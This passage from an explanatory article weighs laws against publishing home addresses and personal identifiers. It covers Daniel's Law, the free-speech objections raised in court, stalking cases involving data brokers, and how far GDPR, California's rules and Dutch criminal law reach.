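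New Jersey's law has a different weakness. The state's supreme court has decided that people seeking damages need not prove anything about the publisher's state of mind. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that the law will probably be struck down as a result, because the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court considering it, had hinted that it might reject a version without such a requirement. The law may still survive because publishers first receive a removal request, and a company that has received a letter from a judge can hardly claim not to know about the problem. But an honest mistake in processing the letter could still cost $1,000. Dozens of lawsuits against brokers are continuing. A federal judge declined to pause them, according to Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*, and the Third Circuit then declined too.

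### The free-speech objection

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the 1989 case over the FBI's criminal records, and other news organisations filed a brief supporting the data brokers in the West Virginia case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026). They supported the brokers because a law that makes a broker pay for printing a true address can make a newspaper pay too. Foretek (2026), in *W.Va.'s Privacy Law Flouts 1st Amendment, 4th Circ. Told*, reports their view that the law should face strict scrutiny and fail it.

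Charles Kratovil, a journalist in New Jersey, discovered from public records that the police director of New Brunswick lived in Cape May, more than two hours' drive away. After Kratovil mentioned the street address at a public meeting, the director sent him a notice under Daniel's Law. Kratovil sued, but the state's supreme court ruled against him in 2025, reasoning that he could report the distance without printing the street and house number. This compromise is sensible for his story, but it would work less well for a reporter who needed to show that an official had bought a particular house with a bribe.

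Earlier rulings give journalists good reason to expect protection. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's name from a report the police released by mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the newspaper did not have to pay damages, because it had lawfully obtained truthful information and the state had not justified punishing it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling records of what doctors prescribed, and treated creating and spreading information as speech. Brokers rely on *Sorrell* because it protected companies that traded in data.

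Publishing an identifier can be a way to campaign for privacy. Betty Ostergren was angry that Virginia's court clerks had put land records containing people's Social Security numbers online, so she posted some officials' records, numbers included. In 2010 the Fourth Circuit held that the state could not punish her for posting them while it left the same records online.

A broad ban on collecting identifiers could also harm researchers. Hong and colleagues had to copy CVs and passports to find out that CommonPool contained them, so a ban would have stopped their audit as well as the harvesting. The GDPR allows exemptions for journalism and research, but these vary by country and come with conditions, so a freelance reporter may struggle to work out which ones apply.

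Advocates for victims reply that selling someone's address to any stranger who pays contributes little to public debate. In a 2023 article for *Lawfare*, Justin Sherman argued that the exceptions for "publicly available information" protect the companies that help stalkers. In a much-cited case from 1999, a man obsessed with Amy Boyer paid an internet information broker, Docusearch, for her Social Security number and the address of her workplace, then waited for her there and killed her.

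The New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the information broker Docusearch had a duty to take reasonable care before selling personal information, because stalking and identity theft were foreseeable results. It also held that the victim's work address was not private, since anyone could see her go there. A court can therefore hold a broker responsible for a careless sale without finding that the address was secret or banning anyone from printing it. The ruling applies only in New Hampshire and helps only after the harm, when a victim or their family can sue.

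States can also protect addresses before they become public. Most have programmes that give victims of domestic violence a substitute address for voter rolls, drivers' records and other official files. Withholding a record raises fewer free-speech problems than punishing someone who republishes it. These programmes don't remove copies of an address that brokers and web archives already hold, so they work best for someone who has just moved.

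The advocates' case is strongest for restricting businesses that sell home addresses to strangers, and weakest for a general ban on publishing them. A law that required notice, fault and a request from the person at risk would avoid the defects in the West Virginia statute. But it would still restrict truthful speech, and courts might not uphold it.

### Who the law reaches

These laws work best against organisations that have a name, an office and money:

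| Who has the details | GDPR | California's deletion platform |
|---|---|---|
| Registered data broker | applies if it is based in the EU, or targets or monitors people there | applies, except to public information and some other data |
| Large AI company | applies if it serves people in the EU | applies only if it is also a data broker |
| Foreign scraper with no European office | may apply, but fines are hard to collect | applies if it trades as a broker of Californians' data, but the state must find it |
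| Person who keeps a profile to themselves | probably exempt | does not apply |
| Anonymous person who posts an address | applies, if somebody can identify them | does not apply |

Registration also depends on honesty, because a broker that doesn't register avoids the 600,000 deletion requests that each registered broker receives, at least until the agency catches it. Stricter rules could therefore give brokers more reason not to register, unless the agency looks for unregistered companies as well as checking registered ones.

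Privacy law has little practical effect on someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it to extract personal details from a copied web archive. No company can close their account, no registry lists them, and the people whose details they extract have nowhere to send a deletion request. If they post someone's address online, that person can ask the website to remove it, which may work on a large social network but not on a forum that exists to harass people.

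Criminal law can apply to individuals whatever software they use. Since January 2024, it has been an offence in the Netherlands to obtain or spread someone's personal details in order to intimidate them. Dutch prosecutors can therefore act before the details are published, but they must prove intent to intimidate, and the police must first identify the suspect.
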